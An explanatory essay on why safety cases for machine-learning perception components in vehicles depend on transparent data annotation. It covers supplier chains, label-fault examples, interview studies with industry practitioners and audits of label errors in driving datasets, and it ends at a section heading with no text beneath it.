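# Transparency of data annotation in the safety assurance of machine-learning components

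## What annotation is and why a safety case depends on it

Data annotation is the process of adding labels to data. In a photograph of a street, an annotator might draw a box around each pedestrian and mark one of the signs as a stop sign. The boxes and the class name "stop sign" are labels. Developers of machine-learning components need many labels because most components that recognise objects in images are trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. People or software can make the labels, or people can correct labels drafted by software.

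Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a training set as n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and each y is its label. They assume that some unknown function f produced every label, so that y = f(x), and the learning algorithm looks for a function h that approximates f. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far h's outputs are from the labels. The algorithm has only the labels, not f itself, so if an annotator got y wrong, training pulls h towards the wrong answer.

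The developer of a safety-related product, such as an automatic braking system that protects pedestrians, also has to convince other people that the component is good enough. Much of the evidence comes from comparing the component's output with labels.

### One image, from the road to the test report

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes in fair detail the early steps in producing nuScenes, a driving dataset that the self-driving company nuTonomy, later called Motional, recorded in Boston and Singapore. Each car had six cameras taking 12 images a second and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, making 20 sweeps a second. The engineers kept two moments per second at which cameras and lidar lined up, and discarded any scene where they could not get the two to match. They also cropped off the top 300 rows of pixels, which seldom matter for driving.

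Before anyone can label such an image, the buyer has to decide on its requirements for the labels and for how people make them. These requirements form the annotation specification, while the annotators work from an annotation guideline. In *Annotation Instructions*, user documentation from the annotation provider Kognic, for example, the buyer lists "cars" among the classes to annotate, and a separate guideline says to leave the side mirrors out of the 3D box around a car. Once annotators have used a version of the instructions in production, Kognic keeps it locked and puts changes into a new revision, so staff can look up which version a label was based on.

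Small rules like this determine what counts as a correct label. Waymo, the robotaxi company, draws the camera boxes in its public dataset around only the visible parts of an object. Paterson and colleagues, in a worked example about stop signs, require a box that contains the whole sign even if something obscures part of it. Suppose a van hides the left half of a sign and a detector boxes the visible half. Under Waymo's rule, the detector's box matches the correct box exactly. Under the other rule, it covers half of the correct box, so its intersection over union (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together) is 0.5. A test that accepts only detections above 0.7 would pass this detection under Waymo's rule but count it as a miss under the other.

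The nuScenes annotators recorded one of 23 classes for every object in an image, along with a 3D box, an identifier that follows the object through the scene, and attributes for visibility, activity and pose. Interpolation between frames filled in some boxes to save time. The team then discarded boxes with no lidar or radar points inside, reasoning that the objects were probably hidden or far away. Tool settings can also leave objects unlabelled. In Kognic's tool, a project can define a region of interest outside which annotators cannot draw, so a pedestrian beyond the boundary gets no label.

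The next step is to review the annotations. Scale AI, the company that annotated nuScenes, ran several rounds of quality assurance, and the nuScenes team then ran its own. The team checked the size and class of each tracked object, and the position, orientation and attributes of each box. They also rendered every scene as a video with the boxes drawn in, because a reviewer easily loses track of the whole scene in an interactive editor, and found several missing labels this way. Finally, they looked at objects of unusual size or position and corrected them by hand.

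After delivery, the developer puts some of the labelled images into a training set and others into a test set. If our image goes into the test set, the trained detector produces its own boxes for it, and software compares them with the labels. In this comparison the labels are the ground truth, which means everyone treats them as correct. The counts of matches, misses and false alarms go into a test report.

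In the car industry, different companies often carry out these steps. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain. The original equipment manufacturer (OEM), such as Volvo or Tesla, makes the complete vehicle. Tier 1 suppliers deliver major systems, such as perception sensors, to the OEM, and tier 2 suppliers deliver components to tier 1. The paper places an annotation company at tier 2, which can leave it two contracts away from the carmaker. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) notes that a company that receives labels from a subcontractor without information about the annotation process cannot judge how reliable the labels are.

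### What label faults do in training and in testing

A label fault is a missing label or one that differs from what the component's intended purpose requires. Because labels are judged against that purpose rather than the annotation guideline, an annotator who follows a bad guideline exactly can still produce faulty labels. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad et al., 2025) defines annotation error to include incorrect, incomplete and inconsistent labels.

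Labels are used twice in the development of a component, and faulty labels do different damage each time. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch warn that poor training labels can put systematic errors into the model, although small amounts of label noise may help it generalise. So the pattern of the faults seems to matter at least as much as their number. A few randomly scattered boxes that are slightly too wide are probably harmless, but a systematic labelling error, which repeats the same fault across similar items, teaches the model to make that error consistently.

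Suppose a guideline defines a pedestrian as "a person on foot", so annotators leave wheelchair users unlabelled. A detector trained on these images learns to treat wheelchair users as background. Now suppose the test set, labelled under the same guideline, shows 1,000 people, 50 of them in wheelchairs. Detector A finds only the 950 people on foot. It scores 100% against the labels, although it missed 5% of the people. Detector B finds all 1,000. The scoring software counts the 50 wheelchair users as false alarms because they have no labels, so B's precision (the share of its detections that match a label) is 95%, and a developer who chooses by the score will choose A.

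Faulty test labels can hide real failures or cause correct outputs to be counted as failures. Abrecht and colleagues warn that this can lead to over- or underestimating what the model can do, and they also note the risk of selecting the wrong model. nuScenes provides a mild example of underestimation. Its annotators used lidar and radar as well as camera images, so some labels mark objects that no camera could see. Fong and colleagues note that a camera-only detector may be unfairly penalized for missing them.

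### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators and standards in several industries, including nuclear energy and air-traffic control, require one. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) outlines a common layout of claims, arguments and evidence. Arguments break the top-level claim into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. If an argument relies on an assumption that needs its own justification, the assumption becomes a side-claim.

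For the pedestrian brake, the top claim might be that the detector finds pedestrians well enough for the car to brake safely within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. A smaller claim, supported by the test report, is that the detector finds a stated share of pedestrians within a stated distance. The report is only as good as the ground truth behind it, so the safety case also needs a claim that the test labels are accurate enough. The evidence for that claim starts with whoever made the labels, which in a supply chain is often another company.

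The University of York's method for building such arguments is called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a reusable argument pattern, which the safety engineer fills in with the project's own documents. Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles.

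Labels belong mainly to the data management stage. In this stage, the developer sets requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, and the rules for labels fall under accuracy. A data generation log records the decisions people made while collecting and processing the data. Hawkins and colleagues also want the final verification data hidden from the developers, so that nobody can tune a model to it. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect against the wheelchair problem. If annotators labelled the hidden images under the same guideline as the training images, the model's output will match the ground truth because both contain the same mistake.

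### What transparency means for annotation

In a safety case, annotation is transparent if the party making the safety argument can find out who or what made the labels, under which instructions, with which checks, and what errors the labels are known to contain. A supplier could meet this standard by showing its guideline and review logs to one customer under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing them.

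Explainable AI is a separate subject from annotation transparency. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition in which an explainable AI gives its audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear. Such an explanation might reveal which pixels led a detector to report a pedestrian, but not whether the annotators had a rule for wheelchair users. A developer can also have complete records of every label and still be unable to follow how a network with millions of parameters uses them. In their list of safety concerns, Abrecht and colleagues put labelling quality under data and incomprehensibility under the characteristics of the network.

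A dataset can be public while its annotation process remains largely undocumented. Academics can download nuScenes for free and inspect any box in it. Yet Scale AI's rounds of quality assurance remain undocumented, and Fong and colleagues say that many details of how their team made the dataset had not appeared in academic publications before their 2025 paper, six years after the full release. They describe this as normal for driving datasets, because outside providers typically do not reveal their quality assurance protocols. Some dataset makers disclose more. The supplementary material to *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, includes the instructions that its annotators at the company Segments.ai received. I would guess that most safety engineers would want the instructions first, but they would still need to know about checks and known errors.

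### Process evidence and product evidence

Two kinds of evidence can support a claim that labels are accurate. Process evidence shows how people or software made the labels, and includes guidelines, training records and review logs. Product evidence comes from inspecting the labels themselves, for example an error rate from a re-checked sample. Paterson and colleagues use both for their stop-sign rule. Their process evidence is that staff were trained before they began labelling, and their product evidence is a later check of a random sample of the boxes. The AMLAS guidance likewise allows a developer to combine an analysis of the process, such as whether at least three people agreed on each label, with expert checks on part of the data.

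Safety engineers were arguing about the relative weight of process and product evidence long before they considered data labels. Habli and Kelly (2007) argue in *Achieving Integrated Process and Product Safety Arguments* that a lack of process assurance can undermine even product evidence that looks very strong. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) raise the opposite worry in *Software safety*, that there is a large gap between showing that a team followed a good process and showing that its software has the integrity it needs. Both papers are about software in general, but both worries apply quite easily to labels.

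Product evidence can come from re-checking a random sample of labels. If a reviewer checks 300 labels and finds no faults, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. But a reviewer who samples boxes will never find a person whom nobody boxed, and has to sample whole images instead. Even then, if one image in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, a random sample of 300 images has about a 74% chance of containing none. A reviewer who does find one will pass the image as correct if they use the same guideline as the annotators. Someone who reads the guideline with the component's purpose in mind could spot the problem in minutes.

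Process evidence can also miss errors. Even with a sound guideline and full training records, tired annotators may skip small pedestrians at the end of a shift, and the resulting error rate can be found only by checking the labels. Both kinds of evidence cost money, and process evidence may require a supplier to disclose records that it considers private. Developers in road vehicles, rail and medical imaging therefore have to decide when they need process evidence, when product evidence is enough, and when the safety case needs both.

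## How information about labels is lost between carmakers and their suppliers

A carmaker that buys labels can always inspect them, but it can see evidence of how they were made only if the company that did the work kept records and is willing to share them. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, in Sweden, have spent several years asking people in the car industry how this works in practice.

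Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. They chose groups because they wanted to cover perception software, data science, requirements and safety, and did not expect one person to know all four. Each interview lasted 90 minutes to two hours and included questions about the safety case. The team then held a workshop where 25 people from industry, including five interviewees, voted on which preliminary findings mattered most. Participants could vote for several findings, but only once for each.

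### Consistency and transparency

The participants cast 31 votes on problems with annotation. Consistency came first with 16%. Correctness got 13%, and pixel precision, which is how exactly a label follows the outline of an object, got no votes. One interviewee said that it is easy to fixate on a label that is two pixels out, but that the team had more trouble with objects whose class changed from one image to the next, because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently".

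Another 46 votes went to problems in how companies work together. Tools came first with 22%, then transparency with 20% and collaboration with 15%. Transparency here means each company can see how its partners developed their part of the system. The carmaker needs this for its safety case because it has to trace design decisions back to the data and labels behind them.

The percentages are imprecise because they are based on few votes. Five people voted for consistency and four for correctness, while ten voted for tools and nine for transparency. Either ranking could have changed if one or two people had voted differently, and Heyn and colleagues call the scores indicative. The explanations people gave in the interviews are more useful than the order of the topics.

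In one of these explanations, which bears directly on the safety case, an interviewee said that a labelling company has to tell its customer what its process is and how it guarantees quality, and the customer then has to judge. On this basis, Heyn and colleagues warn that a buyer without this information cannot judge how reliable the labels are.

A buyer who spot-checks labels can still miss differences in their quality. Suppose two companies each deliver 10,000 labelled images, and a spot check of 300 finds no faults in either set. At the first company, two people labelled every image independently and a third settled their disagreements. At the second, annotators had 20 seconds per image, a limit that Heyn and colleagues give as an example. The second set is probably missing more of the small or half-hidden pedestrians, but the buyer cannot tell this from the spot check.

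### Eighteen types of annotation error

To find out in more detail what goes wrong, Saeeda and colleagues held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. The companies were a carmaker, three tier 1 suppliers and two tier 2 suppliers, one of which does annotation. The researchers divided about 50 hours of transcripts into some 1,050 passages, sorted these by topic and dropped any topic that came up three times or fewer. They grouped the remaining 18 error types under three standard dimensions of data quality.

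| Dimension | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; missing feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; sensors out of step or badly calibrated |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; bounding-box errors; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors driven by bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; misaligned hand-offs; limited review and logging; lack of frameworks and standards; labels that do not line up across sensors |

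Only some of these error types are faults that someone could find in the labels, such as a wrong class. Others, such as a misaligned hand-off between companies, may lead to those faults. The types therefore overlap, and the list can't be used to count how many errors of each type a dataset contains. For example, if a carmaker's rule about vans changes on its way to the annotators and they label a van as a truck, that label is an example of a wrong class, an ambiguous instruction and a misaligned hand-off.

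Four practitioners then reviewed the list through a questionnaire: a system safety expert at a carmaker, a machine-learning engineer at a tier 1 supplier, and a director of customer services and a perception expert at tier 2. All four found it useful. The safety expert compared it to the catalogues used in failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a system can fail and what would result. The machine-learning engineer would use it as a checklist when setting up a new annotation process. The reviewers also asked for some overlapping error types to be merged, and the tier 2 experts wanted a matrix showing each error's severity and probability.

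That last request is a fair criticism. A safety engineer can use the list to decide what to ask a supplier, but it doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Four favourable reviews suggest that people in the industry recognise these problems, which is useful to know but unsurprising.

### Where the information disappears

Several of the eighteen types concern information that one party had and another needed, most obviously in the hand-off from carmakers to suppliers. A senior university researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that carmakers define requirements but may not share them directly with suppliers, and that by the time the requirements reach annotators, "the instructions are incomplete or altered".

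This is an outsider's account, but a perception expert at the annotation company described something similar. Clients often send their own guidelines, which the company frequently revises to make the work more efficient. The expert reasonably argued that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand what to do, and a shorter guideline may well produce better labels. But if the client never receives the revised version, the carmaker's safety engineer may write a safety case that cites a guideline no annotator followed.

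Even if nobody changes a long guideline, an annotator with a minute per image won't look up a rule on page 87, so the carmaker can have the complete guideline on file and still not know which rules annotators applied. To find out, it would need to see how the annotation company trained its staff on the guideline and what mistakes they made.

Information is also lost in the other direction, from clients to annotators. A machine-learning expert at a tier 1 supplier said that annotators sometimes don't understand why they are labelling certain things, and tell their clients they could do better if they knew what the labels were for. The best label can depend on its purpose. A verification expert at the carmaker warned against boxes that underestimate an object's size, because they cause problems in collision avoidance. An annotator who knows that the boxes will train a braking system can include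 the part of a pedestrian's arm that is hard to make out in the dark, which they would have no reason to do if they thought the client wanted to count pedestrians.

Information about labels can also be lost when a carmaker does the annotation itself. A machine-learning expert at one carmaker said that internal teams might explain the details in meetings instead of documenting them properly, and that people soon forget them. Buying labels at least forces someone to write instructions down. A safety engineer who asks about an in-house label two years later may find that nobody recorded the details and that the colleague who knew them has left.

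Records of how labels were checked are also often sparse. The university researcher said that manually reviewing so much data is too expensive, so errors go undetected when there are too few reviewers. A research engineer at a tier 1 supplier said that annotation companies relied on manual review, although the stated aim was 95% accuracy. The engineer added that datasets sometimes come with no information about how people made the labels.

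Without such information, an accuracy figure like 95% is hard to interpret. It could mean that 95% of boxes are correct or that 95% of images are entirely correct, and the second is a much higher standard. If a typical image has 20 boxes with independent errors, 95% accuracy per box leaves only about 36% of images entirely correct (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A quality expert at the annotation company complained that there is no universal benchmark for comparing providers, so a buyer can't assume that two companies mean the same thing by the same number.

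Another reason to keep logs is that reviewers can introduce faults too. In a companion paper on annotation requirements, Saeeda and colleagues quote the same quality expert as saying that a supervisor may change a label because of a different interpretation. If the tool keeps only the final label, nobody can later tell whether the supervisor corrected a mistake or made one.

### Rules that change during the work

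The companion paper draws on the same list of interviewees but examines how companies write and manage the rules for labels. Saeeda and colleagues found that these rules are often vague from the start, for example about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. The rules also keep changing. A researcher at a tier 1 supplier called defining them "mostly an ad hoc process" that develops alongside data collection. At the annotation company, staff sometimes have to add a new property and send finished batches back for correction.

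Changes like these are normal, and probably a good sign, since people discover unclear cases by trying to label them. A safety case needs a record of which labels followed which rules. According to the paper's summary of current practice, companies keep their guidelines under version control and can trace changes. But the head of research at a tier 1 supplier said, "We couldn't trace which annotation version caused which issue", and wanted a record of which batch followed which version of the rules. Such a record only helps if it includes every decision, and it may not include those made in meetings or emails.

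Losing track of which rule annotators followed for each batch creates extra work. Suppose they label 10,000 images under a rule that leaves construction workers out of the pedestrian class, then 40,000 more after the carmaker decides to include them. A developer who knows which batch is which can relabel just the first 10,000, but without that record someone has to look through all 50,000. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes the Annotation Negotiation Card, a form for agreeing on labels in advance, which would attach version information to every batch for this reason.

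The amount of checking can change too. The quality expert said that time pressure had cut manual checks from 10% of the work to 5%. This makes little difference for common faults, but it matters for rare ones. If a fault appears in 20 images of a large batch, a random check of 10% has about an 88% chance of including at least one, compared with about 64% for a check of 5%. A buyer who hears only that the batch passed manual review will not know that less of it was checked.

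Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, which examines what happens when such changes accumulate. Requirements debt is their term for requirements that have become incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated, and that make later changes harder. It grows whenever a team changes what a system should do and puts off updating the documents and tests. One form is semantic drift, in which the written requirements no longer match what the system has learned to do. Another is a validation backlog, which builds up when new software arrives faster than people can test it.

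Saeeda and Abraham say little about labelling itself, but they mention changing label requirements as an early source of debt. In the error study, the head of research at the tier 1 supplier had worked with a list of classes from the US that did not include trams. If the carmaker later adds trams to its requirements but nobody relabels the old images, the earlier test reports stay in the safety case and still look valid. Saeeda and Abraham attribute this kind of debt more to the speed at which data and models change than to negligence. They suggest that companies keep a register of everything that still needs re-validation. This seems sensible, but a carmaker can only list changes it knows about.

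### Why contracts and intellectual property limit what the carmaker sees

Some of this information is lost because of how carmakers buy things. An interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that a purchasing manager's dream is to send a drawing to five vendors and pick the cheapest. This works for a part that a drawing fully describes. But with labels, the buyer and supplier discover much of what they need along the way, and under a conventional contract they may have to repeat the whole commercial process to make a change. They may well settle small questions informally instead, or not raise them.

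The contract may contain little about labels. Another interviewee described getting abstract requirements from customers, such as never missing a pedestrian. Somebody has to turn that into a rule about how much of a person must be visible before an annotator draws a box. According to someone else in the same group interview, carmakers push for better-defined quality metrics, but suppliers find it very hard to come up with them.

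Price makes this loss of information worse. The interviewees agreed that the cost of annotation rises exponentially with quality but only linearly with the number of images. A supplier who wins a contract on price therefore has a strong incentive to save on quality, and doesn't have to hand over review logs unless the contract requires them.

Intellectual property also limits what carmakers can see. One interviewee said that with a normal supplier, the carmaker can see the details of development only at joint reviews on the supplier's site, "because it's IP basically". An annotation company has similar reasons for secrecy, since its guidelines, training methods and checking tools are a large part of what it sells, and its customers compete with each other. A joint review every few months can still be informative if the carmaker knows what to ask for.

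Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, found the same obstacle, supplier secrecy, in ten separate interviews with people from the car and telecommunications industries and from research. One interviewee had to treat a model as a black box because the supplier "don't want to tell us" the details. This is one person's remark about the inside of the model, but a supplier who keeps that secret seems unlikely to be more open about the labels used to train it. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues recommend that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property. They knew of no earlier research on how such protection affects safety cases.

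Formal communication between companies probably adds to the problem. In *Requirements Representations in Machine Learning-Based Automotive Perception Systems Development for Multi-party Collaboration*, Saeeda, Rohacova and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts from a large carmaker, its suppliers and research, and found that the parties rely on formal communication. This leaves a useful paper trail, but an annotator who wonders about one odd image is unlikely to send a formal question through two companies to the carmaker, especially with a quota to meet.

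Carmakers have a legal reason to want more information about labels from their suppliers. One interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that the company must be able to prove due diligence if a case goes to court, and that it is "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says". Some carmakers now look for partnerships instead of conventional purchases. The same interviewee's company had chosen a supplier it could talk to and agree changes with over both the cheapest bidder and the one with the best accuracy.

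Heyn and colleagues support this approach and also recommend that buyers specify the annotation process as well as the labels. The second recommendation is probably easier to enforce, because a contract that requires the guideline versions and review rates with every delivery still applies when a project runs late, when goodwill can disappear. Suppliers could protect some of their secrets by withholding the confidential parts of the records they share.

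### How much weight the interviews can bear

All of these studies are small, and most of the evidence is European. Heyn and colleagues interviewed people in the Swedish car industry, and the 20 experts in the error study came from two European countries and the UK. Many of the companies sell worldwide, so their problems may well be typical, but nobody has run the same interviews in China or the US.

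The studies are also not fully independent of each other. The error study and its companion on annotation requirements use the same interviewees, so when both report that annotators don't know the purpose of their work, both findings may come from one person's remark. Several researchers worked on more than one study. The error study was part of FAMER, a project whose partners include Volvo Cars, Kognic and the perception company Zenseact.

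Employees of Kognic, which sells annotation, co-wrote both Heyn and colleagues' study and the error study. This calls for some caution, because an annotation company benefits if readers blame bad labels on clients' unclear instructions rather than on careless annotators. However, the error study also reports complaints about annotation companies, and outsiders might have had trouble getting these interviews. The confidentiality described in the research also limits the research itself. FAMER's academic partners promise to draw lessons "beyond the critical IP" of the companies, so readers cannot compare the interviewees' accounts with actual contracts and guidelines.

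All of this evidence is reported experience, which is its biggest limitation. One data scientist said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly would have, but the paper gives no data to support the figure. The interviews are good evidence that instructions change on the way to annotators and that records go missing, because people who do the work describe both. They cannot show how often this happens or how many wrong labels result.

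### A pedestrian on a scooter

The university researcher who described altered instructions also said it was unclear in one case whether annotators should treat a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. The error study doesn't trace this case further, but published datasets and guidelines contain enough rules about scooters to show how such a question could pass from a carmaker to a test set.

A carmaker might require its car to brake for pedestrians. The engineer who writes the requirement means anyone on the road who is not inside a vehicle. The tier 1 supplier turns it into a list of classes, with "pedestrian", "cyclist" and several kinds of vehicle, and sends the list to an annotation company. Neither the carmaker nor the supplier has yet mentioned scooters or made a mistake that a reviewer would notice.

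The annotation company now has to write a guideline, and it could find precedents for several different rules. In one set of annotation instructions, Scale AI puts people on non-motorized scooters in a class called "Wheeled Pedestrian", together with people on skateboards and Segways, but excludes motor scooters. It is unclear whether that excludes electric kick scooters, which have a motor but otherwise resemble the non-motorized kind. *Mixed Signals* puts electric scooters in a class for small personal vehicles and counts only people travelling on foot as pedestrians. Its motorcycle class also covers "scooters and mopeds", so an annotator has to know which kind of scooter each rule means.

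Suppose the company's guideline defines pedestrians only as people on foot. Some annotators box the scooter riders as pedestrians, some as cyclists, and some leave them out. This is the inconsistency that worried the workshop participants, but a reviewer can see it by comparing two annotators' work. A supervisor then tells the annotators in a chat message to leave the riders out. The annotators now agree with each other, but their labels are wrong for a car that is supposed to brake for these people, and the disagreement that could have alerted the carmaker is gone.

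The tier 1 supplier receives the labels without the chat message. It checks a random sample, which is unlikely to include scooter riders because they are rare. The summary *data card nuScenes* lists 395 boxes in the nuScenes driving dataset for people using "personal mobility" devices, compared with 208,240 for adult pedestrians. About one in 3,000 of all boxes is for a personal mobility user, so a random sample of 300 has roughly a 10% chance of including even one. In the supplier's data, the riders have no boxes, so a check of boxes would never find one.

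Finally, the supplier puts some of the images into the test set. Like the wheelchair users in the earlier example, the scooter riders are missing from both the training and test labels, so the detector doesn't detect them and its score doesn't drop. The carmaker receives a report that the detector found 99% of pedestrians and puts it in the safety case.

Something similar happens openly in nuScenes. A table in the supplementary material to *nuScenes* (2020) lists which detailed classes count towards the detection and tracking tasks. Construction workers count as pedestrians for both, but "personal mobility" and "wheelchair" are void, so neither task has a class for them. A safety engineer therefore cannot infer from a high pedestrian score on nuScenes how well a model handles scooter riders or wheelchair users.

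The carmaker in the example has no such table. Its safety engineer could ask the supplier what the annotators did with scooters, but would first have to think of scooters. A more useful request would be for every question that annotators raised during the project, with the answers they got. That list would include the chat message, so the engineer could find the problem without guessing it first.

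## What checks of purchased driving labels found

A buyer can check purchased labels directly to find out how many are wrong, which interviews can't show. Engineers have done this with data for cars and trains, and found faults that vendors or human reviewers had let through.

### How Fixy ranked suspicious labels

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute describe an early check of labels that a self-driving project bought from outside vendors. The project sent the vendors short recordings, called scenes, and expert auditors then looked for objects the vendors had missed. Auditing everything cost too much, so the researchers built a tool called Fixy to show the auditors where to look first.

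Fixy first learns what normal labels look like. It takes the organisation's existing labels, which may include some errors, and fits a curve to simple features such as the volume of a box or the speed of an object. The curve gives each value a likelihood, which is high for a speed of 30 miles per hour, for example, and low for 300.

To find objects missing from the labels, the team ran a detection model on each new scene and linked its boxes across frames into tracks, each following one object. Fixy then dropped every track that contained a human label. The remaining tracks were either objects the annotators had missed or false detections by the model. Fixy ranked the most normal-looking tracks first, because a box that keeps the size of a truck and moves at a plausible speed is probably a truck.

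A track's score is the average logarithm of its likelihoods, which makes long and short tracks comparable. Kang and colleagues give the example of an unlabelled truck that the model detected in two frames. The two box volumes had likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and the speed had a likelihood of 0.21, so the score was (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 ≈ −1.17. A false detection whose size jumped between frames would score lower and appear further down the list.

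The team tested Fixy on 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft and 13 of their own. They found objects missing from the labels in 32 of the Lyft scenes. Of the ten suspected errors Fixy ranked highest in each scene, 69% were real, compared with 39% for a hand-written rule that ranked suspected errors by the model's confidence. The 69% covers only the scenes in which the team found errors. If the other 14 Lyft scenes had produced as many suspected errors per scene, all of them false, the figure would be about 48%.

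On the internal data, precision was 76%, against 71% for the hand-written rule, but this result comes from a single scene that had failed an audit. Kang and colleagues also searched one 15-second internal scene exhaustively and found 24 missing tracks, 18 of which Fixy had ranked in the top ten for their class. They don't say whether this was the scene that had failed the audit. They believed the resulting 75% recall was typical of their data, but one scene is weak evidence for that.

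One unlabeled object was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second between other vehicles. The first internal audit had missed it too. These results are several years old and don't indicate how good the same vendors' labels are today, but they show that a vendor's checks and a buyer's audit can miss the same object.

### Error rates depend on what counts as an error

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) had already estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets from other fields. The researchers used confident learning, which flags labels that a model's predictions contradict, and asked five people to check each flagged label. Only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged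 labels.

Carmakers rarely publish error rates for their own labels, so most of the recent figures come from public datasets. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 1,497 images from KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012. These images originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Annotators searched for every visible person, and at least 11 people then answered short questions about each candidate, such as whether it was a real human. The team used the answers to calculate the probability that each candidate's box contained a pedestrian.

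The original annotators had overlooked 683 pedestrians, equal to 76% of the original number of labels, if one counts everybody with a probability of at least 0.5. The count falls to 42, or 5%, if one requires a probability of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 40 pixels, and ignores regions that KITTI marks as "don't care".

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to more classes and three other datasets. Cityscapes also shows street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs. The broad count in the table includes objects with a probability of at least 0.5, and the strict count includes only those with a probability of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 40 pixels. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

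| Dataset | Missing boxes, broad | Missing boxes, strict | Misplaced boxes, broad | Misplaced boxes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 9.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 4.1% |

Wrong classes were much rarer, at 2.6% or less. Many of KITTI's missing boxes probably result from its "don't care" rule rather than from careless annotators. Whether these omissions are label faults depends on the component. A distant pedestrian may not matter to a slow shuttle bus but could matter a great deal to a truck with a long stopping distance.

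The new labels changed the test results substantially. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. The score of RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions and was not tuned to KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that model rankings stayed largely stable across the datasets. But a developer choosing between these two detectors by their KITTI scores would pick RT-DETR-L, by 49 points, under the old labels and Grounding DINO, by 12 points, under the new ones.

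Engineers at the German railway company Deutsche Bahn used a narrower method, described in *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (Freund, Naumann and colleagues, 2026). Their software applies nine rules to flag errors such as a person more than three metres tall or a track whose left and right rails are swapped. They ran it on OSDaR23, a public rail dataset that had already passed a manual quality check, and found 35,931 errors in 1,651,208 boxes, lines and other annotation elements, or 2.18%. For every rule, at least 96% of the flags were correct. But the software reads only the annotation files, not the images, so it can't detect an unlabelled person beside the track.

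### The case for inspection alone

A component learns from the labels themselves, so a buyer who can measure the faults in them arguably doesn't need to know how those faults arose. Process evidence might even have been misleading in these cases. The Lyft labels came from a leading vendor that, according to Stanford DAWN's *Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), had also worked for Waymo, Uber and Cruise. OSDaR23 had a public labelling guide as well as its manual check. The vendor's record and OSDaR23's procedures would both look good in a safety case, but people found the faults only by examining the labels.

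Inspecting the labels also works when a supplier has lost its review logs or refuses to share them. A buyer can guard against a bad guideline it has never seen by writing its own labelling rules, based on what the component is for, and giving them to independent reviewers. If those rules count wheelchair users as pedestrians and the reviewers search whole images, they will find any wheelchair users left unlabelled, whatever the vendor told its annotators.

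This has worked on a large scale, although with scanned documents rather than driving data. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a widely used dataset of 400,000 pages labelled with 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories, and nobody documented who had assigned the original labels. Larson and Leach wrote their own definitions, and seven students spent about two years checking every page. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

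A buyer can measure label errors without the supplier's guideline if it has its own guideline and enough time. The argument for doing without the supplier's guideline is weaker when the buyer has to interpret the errors, find them cheaply, or find mistakes that its own reviewers would also make.

### Telling a mistake from a rule

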